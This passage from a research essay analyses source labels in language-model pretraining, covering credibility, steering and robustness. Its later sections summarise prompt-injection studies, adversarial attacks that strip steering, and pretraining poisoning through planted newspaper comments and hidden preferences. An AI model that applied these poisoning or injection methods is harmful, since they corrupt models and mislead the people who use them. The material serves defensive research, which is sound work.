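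*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) found that models' preference for certain sources could completely override the content, and that simple instructions often failed to prevent this. In *Brand-as-Memory*, Liao and Cao (2026) measured a similar effect with screenshots of news articles. They changed the newspaper's name at the top and varied whether the article cited named sources or relied on anonymous ones and sensational wording. In their main model, the name affected credibility judgements about 1.8 times as much as the quality of the sourcing did. The model still judged a badly sourced article credible when it appeared under a respected name, but not a well-sourced one under a distrusted name.

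However, Liao and Cao asked the model whether the news source was trustworthy, and a good newspaper is still trustworthy when it prints one weak article. Asking whether the story was true would have been a better test of deference. An instruction to judge the evidence and ignore the outlet reduced the effect by 89%, so the model could evidently use the sourcing when prompted to.

The web domain alone had nearly as much influence as the newspaper's name in that model. MeCo and similar methods use the domain as their label, so they might strengthen this deference. Suppose a small local paper is as reliable as the first source in the table (90% and 10%), but a model that has seen few of its pages treats it as a 60% and 40% source. The model would then give the paper's report of contaminated water a probability of 0.27 instead of 0.69. Some caution about an unfamiliar source is reasonable, but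 it becomes harmful if fame counts for more than accuracy, because good reporting from small outlets then has little effect and famous outlets' mistakes spread.

### Who rates the sources

Tests with real outlets depend on somebody's ratings. Ashkinaze and colleagues used a score that combines several published ratings, which broadly agree with one another. This agreement makes the score less dependent on any single rater, but the raters could still share a bias. The ratings also don't measure the likelihood ratio that Bayes' rule needs. The company NewsGuard considers editorial standards, correction policies and transparency when it rates news sites. These are signs of reliability, but turning them into a ratio for a particular claim requires further assumptions.

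In *Decoding AI Judgment*, Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) compared NewsGuard's ratings with those of three older models, which saw only the text of each site's homepage. The models recognized 85% to 97% of the sites that NewsGuard rated unreliable. They made more mistakes with reliable sites, especially when those sites leaned right. Terms associated with the political right also appeared more often in the models' descriptions of unreliable sites.

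This difference may arise because the models are biased against right-leaning outlets, because NewsGuard is too generous to some of them, or because their homepages resemble those of unreliable sites. Loru and colleagues treat the ratings as the standard, while Liao and Cao describe Media Bias/Fact Check, another rating service, as contested and centred on the English-speaking world. Schuster and colleagues argue that no single ranking of sources could suit every context. They consider trust in institutions generally good, but point out that private interests can capture institutions and that people from marginalized groups may be more credible than official accounts on matters that affect them.

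Source labels avoid part of this dispute because they contain no rating. In effect, the rest of the corpus replaces the raters, but it has no published criteria and outlets cannot appeal.

### How to test whether labels help

None of these studies chose its models for having had source labels in pretraining, so while they show that models need better judgement about sources, they don't show that labels would provide it. Ahdritz and Kleiman suggest that training with web domains might help, since a model that learns from pages without metadata has to tell sources apart mainly by style, but they did not test this.

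A suitable experiment would control both what the outlets publish and what the model learns about them.

1. Invent a set of news outlets and write articles for them about yes-or-no facts in a fictional world. Some outlets are right 90% of the time, others 60% or 50%. Vary the number of articles separately, so that fame doesn't go with accuracy, and make one outlet accurate about sport but not about medicine. Other texts, which name no outlet, establish the facts.
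2. Pretrain three models on the same corpus. One sees the correct web domain above each page, one sees no labels, and one sees domains shuffled at random among the pages.
3. Give all three the same post-training.
4. Before and after post-training, measure the probability each model gives to a new claim, first without a source and then with an outlet's name attached.

The change in log-odds should be close to the logarithm of the outlet's ratio. That logarithm is 2.2 for the best outlets, 0.4 for the middle ones and zero for the worst. If the model with correct labels comes closer to these values than the other two models do, the labels have improved its calibration. If its changes follow the number of articles instead, it has learned from the labels to defer to famous names. Testing before and after post-training would show whether any benefit remains.

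The articles should sometimes mention other outlets by name, as real web pages do. Otherwise, the model without labels could not learn about the outlets, and the comparison would favour labels by design. The models should also have well over a billion parameters, since in fine-tuning, models noticeably learned more from reliable sources only at about that size.

An easier first step would be to give the MeCo model and an otherwise identical model the same pairs of contradictory documents, with a web domain above each document. Both models would see the domains in the prompt, but only the MeCo model would have seen such labels in training.

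## Steering a model by its labels

Even if labels don't teach a model which sources to believe, a user can put a label before a prompt to request a certain kind of text. The fourth premise of the safety case is that this technique, called conditional inference, works. In the mixture identity, the user's label replaces the model's estimate of the source.

Steering succeeds only if the intended behaviour appears, the text stays as good as before, and no other behaviour changes unintentionally. Suppose a developer adds a Wikipedia label to reduce abuse, and the model also stops giving advice, which the developer wanted to keep, because encyclopedias rarely give any. Experiments seldom look for such losses. Castillo and colleagues, for example, have a language model score each answer for the requested concept, for following the instruction and for fluency, but these scores provide little evidence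 about the effect on other requests.

### Quiz sites, a forum and Wikipedia

Gao and colleagues put web addresses above test questions for their 1.6-billion-parameter MeCo model after its cooldown. The questions came without worked examples.

| Address above the question | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.6 | 43.2 | 54.7 | 48.4 |
| www.factmonster.com, a trivia site | 70.7 | 45.7 | 60.9 | 52.4 |
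| boards.4chan.org, a forum known for offensive posts | 66.7 | 41.1 | 53.6 | 47.8 |

The cooldown therefore doesn't erase what the model learned about labels. (The paper's introduction credits the six-point gain on CommonsenseQA to an invented address, factquizmaster.com, but its results name the real trivia site.)

The benefit was much smaller in the main test, which used five worked examples per question. Gao and colleagues invented addresses to suit the ten sets of questions, such as socialskillsassessment.com for questions about social situations, and did not test alternatives. With these addresses, the average score rose from 56.7 to 57.2 for MeCo and from 55.7 to 55.8 for the standard model. The addresses probably added little because the worked examples already showed the model that a quiz question would be followed by its correct answer. On CommonsenseQA, five examples without an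 address raised MeCo's score from 54.7 to 63.8. The trivia site's address, which gives the same cue, produced about two-thirds of that gain on its own.

The half-point gain comes from single runs, so it is weak evidence that labelled pretraining makes labels more effective. On CommonsenseQA with five examples, the address raised the standard model's score by 1.3 points and MeCo's by 1.4. On ARC-Easy, it lowered both models' scores.

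Gao and colleagues also had each model write 4,096 short texts from scratch, with and without en.wikipedia.org at the top, and scored them with the toxicity classifier Detoxify. The Wikipedia label made both models' output less toxic, and the effect was larger for MeCo. Since the label also worked on the standard model, part of the effect comes from ordinary pretraining, which includes plenty of text that mentions or links to Wikipedia. Text written from scratch can also be less toxic because its subject is dull. Asking both models to continue the same heated argument would be a harder test.

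### Questions whose answer depends on the place

*MAPLE* tests whether a model changes its answer when the country in the label changes, which is easier to check. The team trained 33 models, each on 41.9 billion tokens of English-language news. In the labelled models' training data, the web address, country and continent appeared above each article.

- Ten models had 500 million parameters. They comprised a labelled and an unlabelled model for each of Africa, America, Asia and Europe, and another pair for all four continents together.
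- Twenty-three had 1 billion parameters. They comprised the same ten, five with only some of the label's fields, and eight with one continent left out.

The team later added a labelled and an unlabelled model with 3 billion parameters, both trained on all four continents.

The main test uses the 1,700 questions described earlier. A model passes if its preference moves towards the right answer for both countries. The last column of the table gives perplexity (lower is better) on news articles for an extra pair of 1-billion-parameter models with a slightly different design.

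| Labels in training | Labels in use | Passed, 1 billion | Passed, 3 billion | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0% | 0% | 9.97 |
| Yes | No | 0% | 0% | 10.45 |
| No | Yes | 6.0% | 21.4% | 9.85 |
| Yes | Yes | 7.8% | 24.1% | 9.33 |

The zeros follow from the design, because without a label the prompts for the two countries are identical. The last two rows show that labelled training adds only a little to the effect of including the country in the prompt. The prompts also named the country in sentences such as "This question is about Sri Lanka", so a model could pass without using the label's fields.

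A model can pass a question by shifting its preference, without choosing the right answer for both countries. The larger labelled model chose both right answers on 8.8% of the questions, and the smaller one on 1.9%. Ordinary pretraining can produce as high a pass rate. Qwen2.5-3B, an open model of similar size, passed 25.3% of the questions when given the same kind of prompt, compared with 25.1% for the labelled model in the same set of tests.

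Labelled training may do more to prevent side effects. Another 17,000 questions already name the country, so they don't need a label. On these, the larger model trained and prompted with labels scored 2.1 points higher than the one trained and prompted without them. Adding labels to prompts for the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 3B lowered its score by 8.5 points, although some other ready-made models improved slightly.

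When the team varied the label's content, the web address alone gave nearly all the benefit of the full label, while country or continent alone gave less. About 43% of the addresses contain a country code, so adding the country often repeats information. But this comparison measured how well models predict news, not whether their answers change with the country. A plain country field might still be the better control, because a user can change it without finding a suitable newspaper.

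As the team gave wrong labels to a growing share of the questions, the labelled models became less accurate, while the accuracy of models without labels hardly changed. Steering requires a model to follow its label, so a wrong label does harm.

In a side experiment, researchers asked the models to answer questions from the World Values Survey as people in 15 countries would. On a map of national values, labels cut the average distance between the models' answers and the requested country's from 6.9 to 1.4 for the 1-billion-parameter model and from 5.8 to 2.6 for the 3-billion-parameter model. But the requested country was among the three nearest in only 3 of 15 cases. The unlabelled models' answers did not resemble any country's, so much of the improvement may come from the labelled models giving plausible answers at all.

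### Labels that bundle several traits

A label brings out everything its texts have in common, including traits the user may not want. According to *Beyond URLs*, a web domain usually reflects a page's format and quality, while the rest of the address reflects its topic. A user who prompts a model with a domain to get the quality of its pages therefore also gets their format.

Strengthening a label makes this easier to see. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* describes how to exaggerate a label's effect, using the raw scores from which a model computes the probability of each token:

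score = score without label + γ × (score with label − score without label)

At γ = 0 the label has no effect, at γ = 1 it has its ordinary effect, and values above 1 amplify that effect. The EPFL researchers had GPT-4o rate continuations of 50 health prompts and 50 history prompts on a scale of 1 to 10. The label named the topic and the format ("knowledge article").

| Prompts | Labels in training | No label | Label, γ = 1 | Label, γ = 1.5 |
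|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Yes | 8.01 | 8.26 | 9.07 |
| Health | No | 7.75 | 7.79 | 7.66 |
| History | Yes | 5.35 | 5.23 | 7.15 |
| History | No | 5.19 | 5.95 | 6.04 |

The label made little difference to the model trained on labels at its ordinary strength, but exaggerating it helped on both topics. These topic labels hadn't sped up training in the same study, so a label can be useful for steering without helping a model learn. Labelled training didn't always have the advantage, though, as the standard model did better on history when the label was a quality score.

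The researchers then asked for a personal blog about fashion and beauty and gave the model the opening "Julius Caesar was assassinated because". At γ = 1, it wrote that his killers feared for their power, then moved on to Roman dress. At higher values, the label overrode the history. The reason became "his taste in makeup" at γ = 2, and at γ = 4 it was that he had worn too much jewelry.

One could try to separate bundled traits by replacing "without label" in the formula with a second label that differs from the first only in the trait the user wants. For example, the two labels could name medical sites with the same style but different accuracy. Accuracy and style often go together on the web, so good pairs may be hard to find.

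### Labels for sources that do not exist

Invented addresses work because models learn from the parts of an address. Keskar and colleagues published samples for two nonexistent pages whose addresses ended in "star-spotted". The model wrote a story about astronomy under CNN's domain and one about a celebrity sighting under an entertainment site's domain. The *MAPLE* tests used invented domains, such as globalfactcheck.org, followed by a country code.

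Asking a model for a kind of source missing from its corpus requires readable labels. MeCo's hashed domain names sped up learning as much as real ones, but a new random string would mean nothing to the model.

An invented label such as factquizmaster.com can influence the model only through its name, because the training data contained no pages from that site. Anyone can put "fact" in a domain name, including people who run conspiracy sites. An invented label may therefore bring out the style of fact-checking sites without their accuracy.

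### Conflicting labels and missing ones

Models can combine some labels that never appeared together in training. When Keskar and colleagues gave CTRL the code for a diet forum and a prompt in the format of its translation data, it wrote pairs of English and German sentences about losing weight.

*Benchmarking and Improving Compositional Generalization of Multi-aspect Controllable Text Generation* (Zhong, Li et al., 2024) measured how reliable such combinations are. The researchers trained models on reviews labeled for traits such as sentiment, topic and tense, and held back some combinations of traits. When they held back only one combination, text generated with CTRL's method had the requested traits 78.9% of the time for combinations seen in training and 75.1% for the one held back. When training covered as few combinations as possible while still including every trait, the figures were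 77.9% and 65.9%.

Those labels were unfamiliar together but compatible. Labels can also point in different directions, as when a Nigerian newspaper's address stands next to the country label "Japan". If a text's two labels, a and b, are independent once one knows the text, Bayes' rule gives the right combination:

p(x | a, b) ∝ p(x | a) × p(x | b) ÷ p(x)

Combining the labels this way favours text that both make more likely, such as a Nigerian report on Japan. But if the labels never occur together in the corpus, the loss never penalizes a model for combining them differently. The model might follow whichever label was more informative in training. A developer who wants one label to take priority would have to include training examples in which the labels conflict and the text follows that label.

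Some desired behaviors have no matching label, such as "friendly, but honest about uncertainty", which no web domain stands for. Castillo and colleagues' model reduces this problem by translating a one-sentence description into a combination of its 844 features, though it can only express what those features cover. Labels also can't supply knowledge that a model never acquired, so the *MAPLE* models trained without data from one continent predicted its news worse, with or without labels.

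### Truth or an encyclopedic tone

A well-trained model given a Wikipedia label predicts what Wikipedia would print. The prediction is true only where Wikipedia is right and the model has learned the fact. If the model hasn't learned it, the label may do harm, because encyclopedia writers seldom admit ignorance. Biographies nearly always include a date of birth, so a model that hasn't learned the date may invent one.

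A label can lead a model to make more correct statements without making it more truthful. Suppose a model gives a date in 40% of biographies without the label and in 95% with it, and 60% of its dates are correct in both cases. The label raises the share of biographies with a correct date from 24% to 57%, but it also raises the share with a false date from 16% to 38%.

Published samples show that models can make confident errors under reputable labels. Given a CNN address dated 20 September 2007, CTRL wrote a story in which President Bush met Prime Minister Tony Blair, who had left office that June. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, the researchers used exaggerated labels and asked a model what Paris is known for. Under a medical news site's address, the model credited the city with the discoveries of insulin and X-rays, which were made in Toronto and Würzburg. Under the *New York Times* address,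 it called Paris the largest city in Europe. The models were small, and a few samples can't show whether the labels made errors more or less common.

TruthfulQA, a set of questions about popular misconceptions, comes closer to measuring truthfulness. Adding the address factcheckfun.com to the prompt raised MeCo's score from 38.5 to 40.1. But it also raised the standard model's score from 35.2 to 37.1, so labelled pretraining doesn't seem to be the cause of the gain.

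A test that needs little compute would compare Wikipedia's address with that of Uncyclopedia, a parody that copies Wikipedia's style, if the corpus contains enough Uncyclopedia pages. The MeCo model would answer multiple-choice questions under each address, with every option written in encyclopedic prose so that tone can't give away the answer. If the model does better under Wikipedia's address, the label conveys more than tone. A more thorough experiment would pretrain a model on data that includes four invented sources: an accurate and an inaccurate encyclopedia, and an accurate and an inaccurate chat forum. The test questions would cover facts that appear only in the rest of the training data. If the model answers better under the accurate forum's label than under the inaccurate encyclopedia's, the label conveys accuracy separately from style.

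Both tests should let the model decline to answer and should count false answers separately from missing ones.

### Steering after post-training

*MAPLE* studied post-training, which Gao and colleagues did not. The team tuned its models on Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and answers, using LoRA, which trains small additions to a model and leaves its original parameters unchanged. After this tuning, the 3-billion-parameter labelled model's pass rate on the place-dependent questions fell from 25.1% to 13.6%, and the share it answered correctly for both countries fell from 8.8% to 5.1%. At 1 billion parameters, the pass rate fell only from 8.2% to 6.5%.

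The way the team prepared the data may have contributed to this decline. They put an invented address, a country and a continent above each Alpaca example to keep the format familiar, but the answers had nothing to do with those labels. Training may therefore have taught the models to ignore the labels. Using labels that matched the content, or none at all, might have preserved more of the effect.

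Other methods have steered models after instruction tuning. The harm tags from *Safety Pretraining* still helped the search avoid harmful answers, and Castillo and colleagues measured all their steering on fine-tuned models. Both teams included examples with working labels in the later training. Neither team put its models through the long reinforcement learning that commercial assistants receive, and it remains unclear whether a web address learned in pretraining would still steer such an assistant.

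## Whether labels protect a model against manipulation

Steering by label is useful only if other people can't easily undo it. The fifth premise of the safety case is that adversaries can't easily override a developer's label with contrary text or forge a label of their own. Adversaries can also attack before training by planting false or malicious text where developers will collect it under a trusted source's name. A defence against one of these threats may do nothing about the others. For example, preventing users from typing a label doesn't correct false text that the model was trained on under that label.

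### Why ordinary text makes a weak label

MeCo's labels are ordinary text, so a forged copy of a developer's label has the same tokens as the original, and the model can't tell them apart. Putting the genuine label first doesn't solve this, because training sequences usually hold several documents, each with its own label, and the model may treat a later forged label as a change of source.

Special tokens are safer, because an application can strip them from whatever users type. That prevents people from forging the token, but they can still imitate the kind of text that usually follows it. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, examined the tags that tell a chat model whether text comes from the user, from a tool such as a web browser, or from the model's own reasoning. They trained probes on identical web text wrapped in different tags, so the probes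 could learn only how the tags affect the model's activations. When they put users' words from 200 real conversations inside genuine tool tags, the style of the text outweighed the tags. In the four models tested, the probes still gave a probability of 76% to 88% that the words were the user's, and at most 20% that they came from a tool.

Mistaking hostile text for the user's also predicted whether attacks would work. In 1,000 attempts to make an AI agent leak a file, the attacks succeeded 2% of the time when the model was least inclined to make this mistake and 70% of the time when it was most inclined to.

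Models probably follow style over tags because the two nearly always agree in training, so training doesn't teach the model to prefer the tag when they conflict. Source labels in pretraining have the same problem, since a Wikipedia label always comes before text that reads like Wikipedia. In work by Korbak and colleagues, the model also followed the prompt over the "good" token when the two plainly conflicted. To make a model follow a label over the surrounding text, developers probably need training examples in which the two disagree.

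### A label in a separate channel

Castillo and colleagues provide such examples and also move the label out of the text. Their main model, MANCELLE-3B, has 3 billion parameters. They trained it on about 500 billion tokens by repeating a 54-billion-token corpus nearly ten times.

Castillo and colleagues derived their labels from a sparse autoencoder. A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, and each number usually helps represent many unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to express each list as a combination of a few "features" from a large set. Many features correspond to something a person can name, such as talk of mortgages. Castillo and colleagues took an existing autoencoder with 65,536 features, built for Google's Gemma 3, and discarded features that were too rare, too common or hard to interpret. They grouped the remaining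 16,261 by meaning and kept the 844 groups that best covered the corpus.

The label for each stretch of training text lists up to 48 of the groups present in it, strongest first, and up to 48 that are absent. An encoder network processes this label, and a decoder network predicts the text. Every layer of the decoder can use the encoder's output for the current stretch through cross-attention, but the encoder receives nothing from the decoder. Typing a feature's name into the prompt therefore only adds words to the text, and the encoder does not receive them as a label.

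Training minimizes two losses at once:

total loss = text loss + 0.1 × feature loss

The text loss is the usual penalty for predicting the next token, given the earlier text and the label. The feature loss concerns the next stretch. If bᵢ is 1 when group i appears there and 0 when it doesn't, and qᵢ is the probability the model gave to its appearing, then:

feature loss = −average over i of [bᵢ log qᵢ + (1 − bᵢ) log(1 − qᵢ)]

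The text loss teaches the decoder to use labels, and the feature loss teaches it to predict them.

Castillo and colleagues spliced the training text by cutting documents at 15% of the boundaries between stretches and shuffling the continuations, so an article about bees might turn into one about bond markets halfway through. At these joins, the label's list of absent groups consists of those that were in the original continuation but are not in the new one, so the label explicitly contradicts what the context suggests.

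When nobody supplies a label, the model uses its own predictions, which depend on the text so far. Whoever writes the prompt therefore influences the label, just as they influence an ordinary model's inference about the text's source. Castillo and colleagues acknowledge that an adversary might manipulate these predictions, though they expect this to require access to the model's internals. The separate channel thus mainly protects labels that somebody sets on purpose.

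### How well the steering held

The researchers tested MANCELLE-3B by setting a topic, asking an unrelated question and measuring how much the topic influenced the answer. With the topic set to loans and mortgages, the model answered a question about why Kobe beef is expensive by comparing the beef to a blue-chip stock. A judge model scored the topic's presence in the answer from 0 to 2. An attacker then added something to the question to remove the topic from the answer while keeping the answer fluent.

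The tests used three main kinds of attack, each on 50 topics. In the first, a language model proposed and refined hostile text up to eight times per topic. The second used reinforcement learning to train a model to write such text. The third used the target model's weights to optimize a few input vectors, which need not correspond to real words. The table gives the topic score before and after each attack.

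| Model and method | Text found by search | Text from a trained attacker | Optimized input vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| MANCELLE-3B, label | 1.33 → 1.23 | 1.38 → 1.33 | 1.30 → 1.06 |
| Pythia 2.8B, fine-tuned on the steering data | 1.66 → 1.41 | 1.65 → 1.14 | 1.66 → 0.56 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, prompt | 1.24 → 0.32 | 1.22 → 0.27 | 1.25 → 0.56 |
| SmolLM3 3B, prompt | 1.22 → 0.24 | 1.20 → 0.35 | 1.22 → 0.41 |

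When attacked with text found by search, MANCELLE-3B kept 92% of its score, while the two prompted models, Qwen and SmolLM3, kept 26% and 19%. Unsteered answers score about 0.3, so the attack removed nearly all the steering from the prompted models.

Pythia, an older open model of similar size and amount of pretraining, is the more informative comparison. Castillo and colleagues fine-tuned it on the same steered conversations, with the topic written into the prompt. It kept 85% of its score against the search, and because it started higher than MANCELLE-3B, it also finished higher. Most of the resistance to this attack can therefore come from suitable fine-tuning, without a special channel. The channel's advantage appeared under stronger attacks. The trained attacker undid the steering on 21 of the 47 topics where Pythia had been well steered, but on only 2 of 37 for MANCELLE-3B. When the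 attack used optimized vectors, Pythia kept a third of its score and MANCELLE-3B kept 81%.

The comparison with the prompted models is less fair than it looks, because their steering instruction and the hostile text were both in the user's message. A model isn't obviously malfunctioning if it follows the later of two conflicting requests from the same user. A fairer baseline would put the topic in the system prompt of a model trained to give system prompts priority. MANCELLE-3B was also attacked at full steering strength, where the chosen label completely replaces the model's own predictions for the answer.

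These tests measure whether a topic survives, not whether a model refuses a dangerous request or ignores a command hidden in a web page. Many safety rules are prohibitions, and results for prohibitions were mixed. Reversing a topic's label steered the model away from the topic, but a sentence describing what to avoid drew the model towards it.

MANCELLE's labels describe content, not source. A label can specify mortgages as a topic, but it can't show that a bank wrote a passage, so the label channel doesn't help the model decide whether to believe a document in its prompt. The same channel could in principle carry a web domain. The domain would then be hard to forge, but the model would still have to learn how far to trust it.

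### A closer comparison and its costs

Pythia and MANCELLE-3B differ in their pretraining data as well as their design, so Castillo and colleagues trained two smaller models on the same data. These were MANCELLE-400M, which has 412 million parameters, and an ordinary model with 399 million. After the attacks, the labelled model scored between 1.25 and 1.50, and the ordinary model scored at most 0.83.

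This is good evidence that the channel makes steering stronger, but weaker evidence that it makes steering more robust. No method had steered the ordinary model above 0.91 to begin with, and that model kept a similar proportion of its score. The comparison also leaves out the method that did best with Pythia, fine-tuning with the topic in the prompt. Splicing documents raised MANCELLE-400M's steering score by 12% at full strength but had little effect on how well steering survived the search for hostile text. Castillo and colleagues think this is mainly because models this small follow instructions poorly.

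The larger model did slightly worse than Pythia on general tests, with a combined score of 0.317 against 0.338. Castillo and colleagues attribute this to repeated training data. The smaller model scored 0.154 against the ordinary model's 0.221, but repetition explains this gap less well because the ordinary model repeated its data almost as often. The smaller decoder doesn't explain the gap either, since an ordinary model with an identical decoder and no encoder scored 0.213. One possible reason is that the model answers test questions using labels it predicted itself, which may be wrong.

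The channel also fails when an attacker can change the model's internals. MANCELLE-3B adds an extra vector for each input token at 14 of its layers. When the attack could also set these vectors freely, the topic score fell from 1.33 to 0.38, close to the score of an unsteered answer. Subtracting the topic from the model's activations removed up to 39% of the score while the answer stayed fluent, a mid-range result compared with the other methods. Someone with that much access could also change the label, so the design offers little protection for a model whose weights are public.

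### Separating instructions from data after pretraining

Developers have mostly tried to solve a related problem, prompt injection, in post-training. In prompt injection, an assistant reads a web page or an email and obeys a command that someone has hidden in it. The usual defence is an instruction hierarchy, proposed in 2024, which ranks the roles in a conversation. OpenAI's version ranks the system message first, then the developer, the user and the output of tools. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) defines the hierarchy as a process of elimination. The model starts with every possible response and, for each role from the highest down, removes the responses that break that role's instructions. It ignores any instruction that would leave no response.

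A team at OpenAI trained GPT-5-Mini, now an old model, against an attacker that kept adapting to it. The model's average score on 16 robustness tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. Its score against people who adapted their attacks rose from 63.8% to 88.2%, so about one attempt in eight still succeeded. Ye and colleagues argue that current defences mostly teach models to recognize familiar attacks. The gain against human attackers suggests that OpenAI's training taught the model something more general, but that failure rate would be hard to accept in an agent with access to someone's bank account.

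Other methods mark the boundary between instructions and data more firmly. StruQ puts instructions and data in separate parts of the prompt and uses instruction tuning to teach the model to respect the difference. In *ASIDE* (2025), the company running the model marks each piece of text as instruction or data, and the method rotates the input vectors for data by 90 degrees, so the same word has a different vector in each role. Qwen3-8B with this rotation scored 71.4% on a test of whether the model keeps instructions and data apart, and smaller or larger rotations did worse.

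The strongest published results come from *Origin Is All You Need* (Zhang, Huang and Gu, 2026), which gives each token one of four source labels: operator, model, user or untrusted. A learned penalty then reduces attention from the user's text and the model's answer to untrusted text. On the paper's main test, hidden commands succeeded 32.5% of the time against an undefended Llama 3 8B and less than 1% of the time against the defended model. Attacks that used the model's own weights succeeded less than 2% of the time.

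Most of the protection comes from the penalty. When Zhang and colleagues switched it off in the finished Llama model and left the source labels in place, attacks succeeded 68% to 90% of the time. The model had trained with the penalty on, so training put little pressure on it to learn to act on the labels alone. Still, the experiment shows that a model can receive a correct source label and barely use it.

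The penalty in this defence suppresses everything from an untrusted source, including facts that a user wanted from a web page. Their tests could easily miss this serious drawback, because in the data set they built, the hidden command was labelled untrusted but the document around it was labelled trusted. A real application can record that a page came from the web, but not which sentence on it an attacker wrote. *Utility Under Attack* (2026), which studies poisoned memories in AI agents, reports the same problem in its own first experiments. If only malicious text is labelled untrusted, the label identifies malicious text perfectly, and any method that follows it looks excellent. The study therefore adds a data set in which a fifth of the harmless text is also untrusted, and another in which the right answer arrives through an untrusted channel.

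All these methods determine whose commands a model should follow, but not whose claims it should believe. A model that treats a web page strictly as data will ignore commands on it but may still repeat its false figures. An instruction hierarchy places all tool output on one level, whether it comes from a medical journal or a conspiracy site. Source labels are meant to distinguish between such sources, so the two approaches could complement each other. Zhang and colleagues note that their source labels could be built in from the start of pretraining, but leave this to future work.

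### Planted text under a trusted name

None of these defences helps if the training data already credits an attacker's words to a trusted source. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) studied how this could happen through public comment sections. Anyone can add text to a newspaper's page by commenting on an article, and programs that collect web text often keep the comment with the article.

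To avoid harming real sites, the team worked with saved pages and replaced existing comments with planted ones. They estimated the chance that a comment reaches a training corpus in three steps:

3.4% of pages have comments × 71.9% of comments survive text extraction × 5.5% of those pages pass the filters ≈ 0.13%

That is a small chance, but commenting is easy to automate, and earlier research found that about 250 planted documents can give a model of any size a hidden trigger. The estimate relies on one public set of filters, and it may be too high because some sites block automated comments in ways that don't show in a saved page.

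Graf and colleagues then pretrained models on text containing planted claims that favoured one company over its rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. The table shows how often their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, preferred the favoured company's version of a statement.

| Planted share of training tokens | After pretraining | After instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.5% | 51.3% |
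| 0.001% | 63.7% | 53.6% |
| 0.01% | 71.2% | 54.6% |
| 0.1% | 71.5% | 54.0% |

One planted token in 100,000 shifted the pretrained model by 11 points. Instruction tuning on clean data removed most of the effect, and more of it in larger models than in small ones. The remaining differences of two or three points are small for tests of this size. But tuning may be less effective at removing a false claim that later training never covers, and it can't help anyone who uses the model before tuning.

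A web domain can make this problem worse. In MeCo's format, the newspaper's domain stands above the whole page, comments included. Suppose that journalists make nine-tenths of the statements on a site, and that they assert a claim 90% of the time if it is true and 10% if it is false. Commenters make the rest and assert claims equally often either way. A model that knows only the domain should use the average:

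ratio = (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5) ÷ (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.86 ÷ 0.14 ≈ 6.1

If a claim has a prior probability of 0.20, a comment asserting it would then raise that probability to 0.61, when it should leave it unchanged. The same claim from a journalist would also reach only 0.61, instead of 0.69. Sharing a domain makes the comment more credible to the model than it should be, and the article less. As a model gets better at learning which domains to trust, an attacker gains more from getting text onto a trusted one.

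### Whether finer labels would help

The obvious remedy is to label parts of a page separately, so that a comment is labeled "reader comment" as well as with the domain. In the example, this would bring the two probabilities back to 0.20 and 0.69. Graf and colleagues suggest similar measures but tested none of them. Developers could remove comments or filter them separately, give less weight to pages that anyone can post on, and compare saved copies of a page to find text that appeared later. Removing or filtering comments looks practical because 85% of the pages with comments in their sample ran on WordPress, which should make comments fairly easy to identify in the page's code.

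Finer labels would help less against someone who takes over the source. Earlier researchers showed that attackers could edit Wikipedia or buy expired domains that training sets still list. The label would then still name the right site, even though an attacker wrote the text. Adding a date to the label might help with a domain that changed hands, since a model could learn that its pages were reliable only up to a certain year. A date would help little against a false sentence in an otherwise accurate article.

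Source labels don't require anyone to recognize the planted text, which is an advantage because content can be very hard to judge. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, planted a hidden preference in fine-tuning data that looked harmless, and it survived all 11 defences they tried on the data. One was a filter given exact details of how the attack worked, and another had a different model paraphrase every answer. Preference labels depend on the same kind of judgement, so they would presumably miss this text too. Draganov and colleagues recommend combining checks on where data come from with audits of the data set and of the trained model.

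Research on retrieval, where a system looks up documents to answer a question, shows that checking where documents come from can stop attacks but has limits. In *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026), the most effective defence excluded any document missing from a register, regardless of its content. However, it couldn't tell a poisoned new document from a genuine amendment to the regulations, and users needed to see amendments most. The check also didn't cover descriptions the system had already extracted from documents, and the attacks that still worked got in through these.

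Pretraining data can also lose its source labels, because some developers have language models rewrite web text before training. Graf and colleagues found that about two-thirds of their planted claims survived such rewriting. A claim that survives without its label stays in the corpus with no record of its origin.

Even an accurate, detailed label may not stop the labeled text from influencing a model. In the fine-tuning experiments on inoculation, a label limited only the traits it described, and "reader comment" doesn't describe a preference for Boeing. A source's poor record might protect the model better than a label, since models relied less on a source's statements when other training text had contradicted that source. But an attacker can choose claims that the rest of the corpus rarely discusses and so rarely contradicts.

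No published experiment seems to have compared models pretrained with and without source labels on a corpus that contains planted text. Graf and colleagues' set-up could be adapted for this with modest compute, since their largest model trained in about nine hours on four server nodes. One model would be trained without labels, a second with only the domain, and a third with the domain and a mark on every comment. A fourth would be trained with those marks shuffled at random, to check that any benefit comes from their meaning. Most comments should be harmless, and some should correct real mistakes in the articles above them. Otherwise a model could pass the test by learning to ignore all comments, and the test would not show that it had also stopped learning from accurate ones.
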